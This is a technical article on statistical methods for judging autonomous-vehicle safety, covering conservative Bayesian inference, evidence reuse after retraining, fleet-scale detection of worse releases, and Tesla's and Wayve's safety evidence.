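The formula also works for other events. Tesla's robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles without an airbag deployment, while people driving Teslas manually on busy local roads have 0.76 major collisions per million miles. If an assessor had been 50% confident beforehand that the robotaxi rate was at most 0.1 per million miles, this record would make them 89% confident that it was lower than the manual rate. To reach 95%, they would have needed a prior confidence of 71%.

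### After a fatal crash

A single death greatly changes the result. The chance of exactly one death in n miles is roughly proportional to x·exp(−xn), which is tiny when x is close to zero. In the worst case, t therefore moves from e down to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death per million billion miles, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre fail on a highway.

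The assessor with t = 0.9 reaches 95% confidence after 75 million miles without a death. With that floor, a death on the next mile cuts the confidence to about 2 in a million. Getting back to 95% then takes a total of about 1.6 billion miles with no further deaths, compared with about 435 million under the classical method.

The floor had no effect when the record was clean, but it has a large effect now. Raising it to one death per trillion miles lowers the required distance from 1.6 billion miles to 0.9 billion. If the assessor sets no floor, the confidence drops to zero and stays there however many more miles the system drives.

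In their own examples with deaths, Zhao and colleagues compared CBI with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely:

| Claimed death rate, per billion miles | Deaths observed | Miles needed, uniform prior | Miles needed, CBI with t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.12 | 1 | 1.15 billion | 3.9 billion |
| 8.72 | 43 | 6.4 billion | 79 billion |

These requirements are harsher than most assessors would intend. Hardly anyone who is 90% confident that a rate is below one per billion means that it is probably one per million billion. CBI uses that extreme because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule it out. An assessor who can also justify a belief about how likely such low rates are will get less harsh requirements, so it makes sense to work out those beliefs before the first serious crash.

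### Where the prior confidence could come from

Everything so far depends on t, which is very hard to justify for an end-to-end driving network. In conventional safety software, much of the justification comes from reviewing the code, but a network's weights can't be reviewed this way. Zhao and colleagues suggest three other sources of evidence: simulation, a separately verified safety system, and the record of similar systems.

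Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, and about 2.3 billion of them without a death would give 90% classical confidence in a death rate of at most one per billion miles. But that confidence applies only to driving in the simulator, and simulators can be badly wrong about crashes, as the study of Leeds intersections showed. If an assessor is only 70% sure that a simulator reproduces the situations that kill people, a perfect simulated record can't justify a t much above 0.7. With that t, the car still needs to drive 212 million miles on the road without a death.

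A separate safety layer is a more promising source of prior knowledge, and the one Zhao and colleagues rely on most. The layer might be a short program that brings the car to a safe stop when its path looks dangerous. Engineers can write down its requirements and test it against them in the conventional way. If the network alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, the layer has to prevent nine in ten of those deaths to reduce the rate to one per billion miles.

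However, the layer has to know what is in front of the car, and in a camera-only car it works this out from the same images as the driving network, probably through another neural network. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about systems with machine learning, give the example of two detectors with separate cameras that each find 85% of vehicles. If their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle only about 2% of the time. If they tend to miss the same vehicles, such as a grey lorry against a grey sky, the figure could be as high as 15%. An assessor can't tell which figure is closer to the truth by reviewing the stopping program, however thoroughly, and should therefore give much more credit to a layer with its own radar or lidar than to one that shares the network's cameras.

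For the third source, the assessor would ask how many earlier systems with similar evidence turned out to be as safe as expected. Too few systems exist to answer that question. Even Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are too few to check a prediction of one death per billion miles. Zhao and colleagues also consider using the reliability-growth models that forecast disengagements. A forecast could supply t if the model's past forecasts at 99% confidence had proved correct, but researchers have rarely tested the models at such high confidence levels.

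Evidence from driving the same car in other conditions can raise confidence a little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, model a car that has driven through the winter and now faces summer in the same city. Their assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below one per 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim being assessed is that the summer rate is below one per 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises confidence in that claim from 84% to 90%. About 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would have the same effect, and further winter driving adds less and less. The model doesn't yet cover software changes, which raise a similar question.

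The choice of t is a judgment. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend formal interviews with experts, which might ask how surprised they would be by particular failures. The paper also advises recalculating with each value of t that the same evidence can support. That is essential here because lowering t from 0.9 to 0.8 more than doubles the required mileage, and an assessor who starts at 0.95 needs no road test. The assessor should also fix t before seeing the test results. Otherwise, a developer with 200 million clean miles could work backwards and choose a t of 0.72 because that value makes its mileage sufficient.

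In 2019 Zhao and colleagues wrote that how to support strong enough priors "remains an unsolved problem", and it is still unsolved for end-to-end networks. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the known ways to reduce test driving for driver assistance and automated driving. It found that all of them had missing links or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing.

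### The worst case depends on the claim

The worst-case prior for one claim may be too optimistic for another. Suppose the assessor with t = 0.5 wants the expected death rate after 297 million clean miles. The two-point prior above gives 1.5 deaths per billion miles. Moving the doubtful half of that prior from just above 10.9 deaths per billion miles to about 5.4 raises the result to 1.9. A system with the lower rate is more likely to pass the test cleanly, so more of the doubt remains afterwards and adds to the expected death rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst-case prior for one quantity to calculate another always errs towards optimism.

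Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst case for another quantity, the chance that software will handle its next m tasks without failing. They divide the possible failure rates into ranges, and the assessor gives a probability for each range. For a claim of about 99% confidence in the next 46 tasks, they compare a uniform prior with the worst prior that assigns the same probability to each of three ranges:

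| Failures observed | Tasks needed, uniform prior | Tasks needed, CBI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

Even a seemingly neutral uniform prior adds a lot of confidence. When testing produces no failures, this prior reduces the required testing to a tenth of the amount that the stated beliefs alone can justify.

Their work also shows that the assessor needs to state those beliefs over at least three ranges. With only two, a single failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, however many successes there are. The assessor also needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. Driving software certainly isn't perfect, so the difficult part is justifying the probabilities.

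### Doubts about independence

CBI as described so far assumes that a failure on one mile doesn't affect the chance of a failure on the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax this assumption by adding a second unknown, the chance that a failure on one mile is followed by a failure on the next. When that chance is close to 1, failures come in long runs, with long stretches without failures between them. A car that drives well in dry weather and badly in snow would behave a little like this. It could pass a very long test in a dry year and still have a high failure rate over its lifetime.

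Write d for the assessor's prior probability that failures cluster. In the worst case, all of d goes on a system with a failure rate just above p and nearly perfect clustering, whose chance of a clean record hardly falls as the miles mount up. If d is no larger than 1 − t, and the assessor sees no reason to expect failures to be unusually spread out, the confidence becomes

t·exp(−en) / [ t·exp(−en) + d + (1 − t − d)·exp(−pn) ]

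With t = 0.9 and only a 1% doubt about clustering, the earlier example changes as follows:

| Clean miles | Confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 91 million | 95% |
| 412 million | 98% |
| 1.6 billion | 95% |
| 5 billion | 38% |

The confidence rises, peaks and then falls as the car drives more miles without a fatal crash. A system with one death per billion miles should have had about five deaths in 5 billion miles, so a clean record over that distance is hard to reconcile with the assessor's own idea of a good system, and clustering explains it better. With a 5% doubt, the confidence never reaches 95%.

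Salako and Zhao show that this eventual decline happens with any belief in clustering, however small, unless the software might be free of faults. Fault-free software is plausible for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant but not for a driving network. Even well before the decline begins, a small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the conclusion. In one of their examples, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 per 100,000. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the 99% confidence limit rises to 1 in 10.

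Oddly, a few failures can help, because if a system fails and then recovers, its outcomes can't be perfectly clustered. Confidence can then approach certainty after a very long run of further successes. This requires much more testing, and more still if the failures were consecutive.

Perfect clustering is an extreme assumption, so the result doesn't justify rejecting a car for having too few failures. But it does show why an assessor should check whether a long test without failures included only easy conditions, or whether the detection method missed some failures. Both are concerns with Tesla's supervised miles, since drivers choose when to use FSD and some of the worst crashes destroy the equipment that would have reported them.

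### How much detail failure records need

An assessor may know that a system failed without knowing how. Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that either allows the driving network's plan or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when the plan is safe or by allowing a dangerous one. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the combined failure rate is below some limit, and starts with 90% confidence in a much lower rate.

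The level of detail in the failure record makes no difference when there are no failures, but it can matter enormously after one. Suppose the monitor allows a dangerous plan. If the record gives the type of failure, the worst case includes a good monitor that almost never makes this mistake and whose few errors are nearly all needless interventions. Such a monitor would be very unlikely to produce this failure, so the failure is strong evidence against the monitor being good. If the record gives only the number of failures, the same good monitor fits the data much better, because the failure could have been a needless intervention.

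In the example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it fails. A million cars, each making ten decisions a second, would make that many in 25 hours of driving. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and can justify a minimum rate for each type, then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore the lost confidence. With the coarse record, which omits the type, the calculation gives about a thousandth of that number. If the assessor knows the type but can justify a minimum rate only for the two types combined, no number of correct decisions is enough to restore that confidence.

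The coarse calculation also uses CBI, which finds the worst case for the data it receives but doesn't account for information missing from the record. This is dangerous because an assessor could reasonably believe that the answer is conservative. To fix this, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types that fits the record and using the lowest.

The numbers come from a model of a single component, and the paper doesn't convert decisions into miles or crashes. It also assumes that someone can correctly label each decision afterwards, which is hard when the monitor intervened and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The lesson for record-keeping still applies to whole cars, because a count of major collisions doesn't distinguish a car that failed to see a pedestrian from one that braked for no reason and was hit from behind. Tesla's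 European file and its redacted federal reports both omit the type of failure. A developer that wants credit for prior confidence should log the type of every failure from the start, because this information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

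## Deciding what evidence survives retraining

Every calculation so far assumes one unchanged system, but Tesla's record covers many releases. By the time the miles are analysed, customers are using newer software. The collision data in the European file stop in October 2025, when Tesla froze them for an audit with the Dutch regulator that took several months, and the Netherlands approved FSD the following April. An assessor has to decide how much of the record from old releases still counts as evidence about the current one.

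### How retraining can undo good behavior

An engineer who changes the minimum following distance in a rule-based planner can find and retest every function that uses that number. The rest of the code behaves as before. Retraining a neural network adjusts weights that it uses for everything, so new examples of roadworks may also change how the car approaches a crosswalk. Machine-learning researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for the loss of old abilities during new training.

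An overall score can hide such losses. FSD failed 2,267 of its 233,021 fixed-route tests in Europe. Suppose the next release took the same 233,021 tests and failed 2,000. It might have fixed 267 failures and introduced none, or fixed all 2,267 and introduced 2,000 new ones in places where the old release had never failed. A developer should run both releases on the same tests and report fixes and new failures separately.

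Former Tesla employees told Reuters that each FSD update improved some driving behaviors and worsened others. Managers often started new projects in response to news reports or social media posts, for example about railroad crossings. Two screens in the Utah labeling office showed miles between interventions, which one former employee compared to the stock market. These accounts are weak evidence about overall safety, because a figure based on too few miles would go up and down by chance even if the software never changed.

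Tesla's European file, by contrast, cites falling disengagement rates as a sign that FSD is becoming safer, and refers readers to Study 4 for the figures. Study 4 is about driver fatigue and contains no disengagement rates. Tesla could show whether the rates are falling by publishing interventions per mile for each release on a fixed set of roads.

Retraining that improves the network can make the car less safe if a separate monitor checks the network's plans. Suppose the old network produces 100 dangerous plans per million miles and the monitor stops 99 of them. Retraining cuts the dangerous plans to 50, but these are harder to recognize and the monitor stops only 48. The car now carries out two dangerous plans per million miles instead of one. Developers therefore need to retest the whole car, even if the only part they changed has improved.

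### Restarting the count

The strictest policy is to discard the miles already driven whenever the software changes. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes this as the normal assumption in statistical assessment, because the methods estimate a failure rate that must stay the same between the test and future use.

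Few developers could drive enough miles to start from zero with every release. Tesla's robotaxis would need 3.9 million miles without an airbag deployment to show a lower deployment rate than manually driven Teslas on busy local roads. That would take seven weeks at their mid-October pace, so no release would finish the test if Tesla replaced the software every month. Starting from zero also discards the previous release's evidence when the new release has only one small change.

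### Pooling all releases

Tesla's public safety page pools twelve months of driving across all software releases, which makes the collision rate look more certain than it is. With the 830 major collisions in the February 2026 update, the usual 95% margin of error is about 7%. But suppose the true rates of successive releases vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20%. The 95% range for the next release would then extend roughly 40% either side of the pooled rate, and more miles on old releases wouldn't narrow it. Tesla could estimate the actual variation between releases from its own records, which would be more useful than pooling another billion miles.

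Pooling also delays the discovery of a bad release. At Tesla's recent growth rate, a release twice as dangerous as its predecessors would raise the twelve-month rate by only about 12% in its first month. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues more generally that a good statistical record may not continue if an update introduces a major safety problem.

Tesla's file does compare years, using January to October of each. The rates below are major collisions per million FSD miles in North America:

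| Road class | 2024 | 2025 | Change in major collisions (95% interval) | Change in minor collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.101 | 0.118 | +17% (−22% to +75%) | −6% |
| Arterial | 0.241 | 0.144 | −40% (−71% to +23%) | −43% |
| Urban collector | 0.672 | 0.383 | −43% (−58% to −22%) | −40% |
| Local access | 1.039 | 0.597 | −43% (−68% to +4%) | −43% |

For major collisions, only the fall on urban collectors is statistically significant, and the highway increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Minor collisions fell significantly on all three classes of non-highway road, which strengthens the case for improvement. The rates for manually driven Teslas with active safety features barely changed, apart from a 10% fall in major collisions on arterial roads.

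It is less clear that better software caused the improvement. FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold between the two years, so many of the drivers were new. On urban collectors, FSD's rate of major collisions also fell before Tesla released version 13 at the end of 2024, from 0.92 per million miles in the first half of that year to 0.50 from July to October. The 2025 average was only 23% below the July-to-October rate, a difference that could be chance. Splitting 2024 after looking at the data exaggerates the contrast, but it still shows that comparing two years can't reveal which release helped.

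The 2025 average hides changes in the other direction. On local access roads, the rate was 0.24 in the first quarter, 0.64 in the second, 0.53 in the third and 1.16 in October. The October jump may be noise, but the season explains little of it, because the rate for manual driving on the same roads was only 9% higher in October than in the third quarter.

### Carrying over part of the record

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticize both policies as all-or-nothing. Reusing all the evidence from the old release can produce overconfidence, and discarding all of it is wasteful. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets an assessor carry over part of it if they can state how likely the new release is to be no worse than the old one.

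Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to this case in 2020. As before, write t for the prior confidence that the old release's failure rate is at most e, and p for the highest acceptable rate. Let d be the probability that the new release is worse than the old one. If the old release drove N miles without a failure and the new one has driven n, the worst-case confidence that the new release meets the target is

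(t − d)·exp(−e(N + n)) / [ (t − d)·exp(−e(N + n)) + (1 − t)·exp(−p(N + n)) + d·exp(−pn) ]

The last term covers the case where the old release was excellent and the new one just misses the target. The old miles don't appear in this term because an excellent old release would produce a clean record, so only new miles can rule the case out.

Take the earlier example, in which an assessor with t = 0.9 needed 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that a car was no worse than human drivers. The developer has driven those miles and then retrains the network:

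| Doubt that the new release is no worse | New miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 1% | 19 million |
| 2% | 35 million |
| 5% | 72 million |

If the developer is only 95% sure that retraining did no harm, it would do slightly better to disregard the old release and start again with the same prior confidence in the new one. Miles driven with the old release are useful only if the developer is already almost sure that retraining did no harm.

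Oddly, the formula can also lower confidence in the new release as the old release's clean record grows. With a 1% doubt, confidence first rises to almost 99%, but it would fall to 53% if the record reached 40 billion miles. A clean record that long implies that the old release was nearly perfect, and the assessor's stated beliefs allow all the doubt to apply to that case. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier work, where confidence peaked after about 500 million successful tests.

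Their solution is a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe, with confidence φ, that the new version is no less safe than the old one however safe the old one was. As the old clean record grows, the worst-case confidence in the new version then approaches

φ·exp(−en) / [ φ·exp(−en) + (1 − φ)·exp(−pn) ]

This is the basic CBI formula for a clean record, with φ in place of t. A long enough old record therefore lets the assessor replace their prior confidence in the new release, t, with their confidence in the change, φ, but no amount of old driving can raise the starting confidence above φ. If e is one death per billion miles, an assessor with t = 0.5 who ignores the old record would need 297 million clean miles on the new release. With a very long old record, they would need 75 million if φ is 0.9 and none if φ is 0.95.

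Some engineering changes justify a high φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can stop the system but can't cause a new dangerous failure. The new version then fails only in situations where the old one also failed. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, since the new network may fail where the old one succeeded. They also note that developers may change a car to improve its performance, which doesn't necessarily make it safer.

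A developer could try to justify φ from its history of updates. If none of its last 20 releases was worse than the one before, the 95% lower limit on the chance that the next is no worse is 86%. Raising that limit to 99% would take about 300 such releases, with enough data on each to know that it was no worse. These theorems also require a record without failures, so they could apply to a driverless fleet that has had no airbag deployments, but not to FSD, which has had hundreds of major collisions.

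### Staged deployment

A developer can also limit the damage from a bad release by giving it to a few cars first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much more driving each stage can justify. They ask how likely the system is to drive a given distance without a mishap, which could be a fatal crash or something milder, rather than estimating a failure rate.

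The simplest version starts with a prior confidence P that the system has no dangerous faults at all. After n safe miles, the chance of driving another k × n safely is at least the lowest value, for any x between 0 and 1, of

[ P + (1 − P)·x^(k+1) ] / [ P + (1 − P)·x ]

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first n miles. If x is close to 1, the faults are so rare that they will probably stay hidden over the next stage too. If x is close to 0, the clean record has almost ruled them out. The chance of no mishap is lowest at an intermediate value of x, where it is 94% for P = 0.9 and k = 5.

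| Next stage, as a multiple of past safe miles (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% confidence | P needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Short stages need much less prior confidence than long ones. But a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. With k = 5, one safe year justifies five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half more for a fleet that has grown steadily from nothing.

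Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to believe that a self-driving car for public roads is free of faults. For early testing of such cars, they offer an approximation that assumes the assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million km. The developer can then drive three times the past safe distance in each new stage and keep a 90% chance of no mishap. After a safe month with one test car, the developer could run three. If the fleet reached nine cars and a total of 13 car-months of safe driving, the developer could run those nine for another 4.3 months.

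The approximation holds for about the first million kilometres. In early 2026, Drive Tesla Canada put Tesla customers' FSD mileage at over 20 million miles a day, or a million kilometres about every 45 minutes. Staging can still prevent a disastrous release from reaching every car at once, but this calculation can't justify most of the expansion that follows.

The early stages also have to resemble the later ones. If the first cars belong to enthusiasts who watch the software closely, their record may not apply to a commuter who has stopped paying attention. Choosing the cars at random would avoid this, but pedestrians and other drivers would still bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. Because of this ethical objection, the developer needs good evidence from simulation and track tests before the first stage.

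### What a large fleet can detect

Tesla's supporters can reply that evidence from old releases is unnecessary because a fleet this large quickly produces enough data on each new one. At 20 million miles a day and one major collision per 5.3 million miles, a release used by the whole fleet would have about 113 major collisions in 30 days.

Suppose an analyst compares one such month with a month on the previous release. If the old release had 113 collisions, the new one would need at least 145, a rise of 28%, before the difference became statistically significant. A release whose true rate was 28% higher would reach that number only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the ratio r of the new rate to the old must satisfy

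ln r = (1.96 + 0.842) · √( 1/x + 1/(r·x) )

where x is the number of collisions expected at the old rate. With x = 113, r is 1.41. The same calculation for other events gives:

| Events compared over 30 days | Expected at the old rate | Rise needed for significance | Rise with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major collisions, 20 million miles a day | 113 | 28% | 41% |
| Major collisions, 29 million miles a day | 164 | 23% | 34% |
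| Major collisions on local access roads, 20 million miles a day | 14 or 15 | 90% | 140% |
| Deaths at the average American rate, 20 million miles a day | 6 or 7 | 150% | 250% |

A large fleet can therefore catch a disastrous release within a month, but it could easily miss one that was 20% worse. It could also miss a release that doubled the danger on residential streets while improving slightly elsewhere. A release that was 41% worse would cause about 46 extra major collisions during the month needed to detect it.

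Failing to find a significant rise in collisions isn't evidence that the new release is as safe as the old one. To show that it is at most 20% worse, with a 5% risk of passing a release that is exactly 20% worse and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally safe, Tesla would need about 372 major collisions on each release. That takes roughly 99 days of fleet driving per release, or 68 at the faster pace. If Tesla updates the software more often than that, major collisions alone can't establish even this modest claim for any release. Emergency-braking counts can give a much earlier warning if the developer has checked that these counts track collisions from one release to the next.

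Comparing one month with the next can also make a release look worse when the rate has risen for other reasons. In Tesla's file, the highway rate for manually driven cars with active safety features rose 44% between the third quarter of 2025 and October, for reasons unrelated to FSD. The FSD highway rate rose 32% over the same period. Anyone comparing only the FSD rates would have blamed any release introduced that month, although FSD had improved slightly relative to manual driving.

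Tesla could avoid this by giving the new release to a random half of the fleet and leaving the old one on the other half for 60 days. Each half would have about 113 major collisions at the old rate, so the test would be as sensitive as comparing two whole months, and both halves would have the same weather and traffic. Tesla should also set a rule in advance for stopping early that allows for repeated checks, because checking the totals every day and stopping at the first significant difference would raise the false alarm rate far above 5%.

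### How approval rules treat updates

Approval rules mostly govern how a manufacturer manages updates. UN Regulation 156, which applies in Europe, requires manufacturers to have a certified process for software updates, to assess whether each update affects an approved system, and to return to the approval authority if it does. This works reasonably well when an update changes the radio but not the brakes, but retraining an end-to-end network changes the approved driving function every time, even if its written description stays the same. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, so nobody approves updates in advance, though NHTSA can seek a recall afterwards.

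Safety standards add requirements but don't specify how many miles driven before retraining still count as evidence. Salako and Muhammad note that ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in cars, requires developers to manage changes and allows "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a component's past service. Tesla writes that FSD has been "proven in use" across all types of road. The miles behind that claim come from many versions of the network, but the usual statistical methods for such arguments assume that the system stayed the same.

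Bishop and colleagues explain that under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, developers keep updating the safety case with evidence from the road. The argument templates by Bloomfield and colleagues cover whether a change is adequate, whether developers have implemented and deployed it correctly, and whether they have the infrastructure to manage it. Other industries ask for a comparison with the existing product. American regulators, for instance, can clear a medical device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that such frameworks don't specify how much a belief that the new version is no worse should affect the safety claim.

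A regulator could close much of this gap by requiring companies to report collisions, interventions and miles separately for each release. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging the software version with every decision a safety monitor makes, so that an assessor can select only the data that match the system under review. Tesla would need similar records to diagnose its own failures, but it withholds the version from its public federal crash reports and leaves it out of its European collision tables.

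## Arguing safety with a small fleet: Wayve

Tesla's customers drive millions of miles a day on each new release. Wayve has no car owners using its software yet, and its only public service has at most 15 cars. In late April, Tesla's customers took about 22 minutes to drive as far as those 15 cars might in a year. Wayve therefore has to base most of its safety argument on other evidence.

### Adding up the risk of separate situations

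A developer with few miles can divide driving into situations, such as overtaking a cyclist or joining a roundabout, and estimate the risk of each. Write f for how often a situation comes up per mile and c for the chance that the car crashes when it does. The collision rate is then

λ = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

A small supervised fleet can measure the frequencies, because they depend mostly on the roads. The developer can estimate the crash chances in a simulator, which can repeat a rare situation as often as needed. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist once every 50 miles, or 20,000 times per million miles. If the simulated car completes 3 million varied overtakes without a collision, the rule of three limits the crash chance c to one in a million. Overtaking cyclists then adds at most 0.02 collisions per million miles.

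Leaving a situation off the list lowers the total, so a careless developer gets a better result. Wayve has worked on this problem with WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick. According to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025), their framework, OASISS, is used to check the data that developers use to train and test a driving system. In the completeness step, developers check whether the data cover everything the car may meet, including conditions it isn't designed for. A car that isn't meant to drive in snow still needs snowy test scenarios if it will operate in London, where it occasionally snows. In the representativeness step, they check whether situations appear in the data about as often as they do on the road. Developers can then argue that the car is safe despite any requirements it doesn't meet, so the result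 depends heavily on how readily an assessor accepts their reasons.

OASISS assesses data, but a network trained on excellent data can still drive badly. Representative data also contain very few rare situations. A developer needs to test the network in those situations far more often than they occur, then weight the results by their real frequencies when calculating the total risk.

### Driving in hundreds of cities

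Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without first mapping the roads or writing code for local quirks. In slides on Wayve's AI-500 Roadshow, a test tour, Simone Fabris sorts some of the places by how much local training data the network had. It had none for Minato in Japan and little for Seattle or Vancouver. Fabris reports "strong zero-shot adaptability", meaning the network drove well in places it hadn't trained on.

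Such tests help show how well a network drives somewhere new, which Tesla's American collision data do not. The number of cities can serve as a sample size. If a company tested 300 randomly chosen cities and found none where its car drove unacceptably, the rule of three would put the share of such cities below 1%. But the company would have to define "unacceptably" beforehand, and short visits reveal only large problems. A car that drives 50 miles without needing a takeover could still need one every 17 miles on average. To support the word "strong", Wayve would need to publish interventions per mile for every city, including those where its car drove badly.

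Wayve reports that 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle improved its network's performance on that vehicle eightfold, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. This suggests the network adapts quickly, but it doesn't show how well the network drives afterwards. An eightfold improvement could mean going from one intervention every 2 miles to one every 16, or from one every 2,000 miles to one every 16,000.

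Outside experts have also ridden in the cars. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, independent engineer Dickmann (2025) describes moving from scepticism to "cautious optimism" after a December morning in one. An expert can spot clumsy driving on such a ride but is unlikely to see rare failures, because a car that needs human intervention once every 1,000 miles on average has a 96% chance of driving 40 miles without it.

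### Learned simulation

Wayve's GAIA models are neural networks that generate the camera video its driving network needs for simulated tests. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a version that generates matching views of British, American and German roads from several cameras and lets engineers control the scene. Its successor, GAIA-3, can also generate dangerous what-if scenarios, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

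Wayve says early studies show that GAIA-3 testing "closely mirrors" real driving. It also reports a fivefold fall in the rejection rate for synthetic tests, which presumably means that engineers discard fewer of the generated scenes. That makes the simulator more efficient to use but doesn't show that it predicts crashes.

Even a measured agreement rate could mislead. Suppose the network fails 10 of 10,000 real scenarios. A simulator that always predicts a pass would match the real result in 99.9% of them but catch none of the failures. One that correctly predicts 99% of passes and 99% of failures is much more useful, but it reports about 110 failures, eleven times the true number. Wayve should therefore report agreement separately for scenarios the car passed and those it failed. To show with 95% confidence that a simulator catches at least 95% of real failures, a developer needs about 60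 real failures, and the simulator has to reproduce them all. A small fleet won't have 60 collisions, so most of these failures would have to come from takeovers or track tests.

*Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018), an early Wayve paper, describes a car that learned to steer in simulation and then averaged 3 km between interventions on a real lane-following task. The researchers also calculated standard open-loop scores, which compare a network's output with recorded driving without letting the network control the car. These scores were convenient but didn't predict how well the car drove.

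Researchers have not yet established whether learned simulators are good enough for formal safety evaluation. EVMagz reports that Wayve and WMG are studying this in a government-funded project called DriveSafeSim. A regulator can already use simulated failures to decide what to test on the road, but has much less reason to accept simulated passes in place of road miles.

### Safety checks and the safety case

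Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that "we can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away", and that the architecture must support a "robust behavioral safety case".

Shirouzu reports that Wayve's end-to-end system produces a "safety map" of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths through it. Wayve's engineers argue that hand-written safety rules become brittle in situations nobody foresaw. That criticism is fair, but a safety map from the same system may miss the same hazards as the driving network.

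Fabris's slides also list "high precision" and "high recall" under safety. For a check on the network's plans, recall is the share of dangerous plans it catches, and precision is the share of its interventions that were necessary. An assessor should ask for recall on the network's own mistakes. If a check catches 99% of all hazards but only 60% of those the network misses, it prevents 60% of the collisions the network would have caused.

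Wayve also has a safety case, or is at least preparing one. Its job advertisement for a *Robotaxi Safety Programme Lead* mentions both a safety case and a safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. But outsiders can't assess a safety case without seeing its claims and evidence.

| Evidence | Figure from Wayve | Assertion without a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in many cities | Hundreds of cities | "Strong" performance without local training data |
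| Moving to a new vehicle | Eightfold improvement from 100 hours of data | Readiness for many makes of car |
| Learned simulation | Fivefold fall in rejected tests | Simulated results that "closely mirror" the road |
| Safety checks | None | High precision and recall |
| Safety case | None | A structured case for robotaxi service |

None of these figures is a rate of collisions or interventions per mile. Nordqvist notes that Wayve has tested on London's roads since 2018, so it probably has the data to calculate both rates. Publishing the miles, interventions and collisions from those years, separately for each release, would strengthen its argument more than visiting another hundred cities.

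### What the London trial can show

In September, Wayve and Uber opened a one-year trial service with up to 15 cars. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the same category as ordinary Uber cars. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that this licensing route requires a licensed driver who is ready to intervene and legally responsible throughout the journey. A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless trials since May, but by early September no operator had completed the scheme's first stage in London.

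Assume each car drives 30,000 miles in the year. That is 82 miles a day, or more than eight hours of driving at 10 mph. The fleet would cover 450,000 miles, and if it had no collisions, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate would be

3 / 0.45 million = 6.7 per million miles

People driving Teslas manually on Europe's urban collectors have 0.45 major collisions per million miles, so a clean year couldn't rule out a rate nearly 15 times as high:

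| True rate of major collisions | Chance of none in the trial |
|---|---|
| Same as the manually driven Teslas | 82% |
| 5 times as high | 36% |
| 10 times as high | 13% |
| 15 times as high | 5% |

The 15 cars would need almost 15 years without a major collision to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher than the Tesla drivers'. Prior evidence doesn't help much. Under conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor who was already 80% confident that the rate was at most 0.1 per million miles would, after a year without a major collision, be only 82% confident that it was below 0.45. The measured rate would also be that of the network and a professional driver together.

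An assessor could learn much more from the takeovers. Suppose the drivers take over once every 100 miles, or 4,500 times in the year, and simulation shows that 45 of those takeovers prevented a collision. The network alone would then have had about 100 collisions per million miles, with a 95% range of 73 to 134, which would show quite clearly that the system isn't ready to drive alone. Even if there were no collisions and no takeover prevented one, the upper limit for the network alone would still be 6.7 per million miles, so the trial couldn't show that the system is ready.

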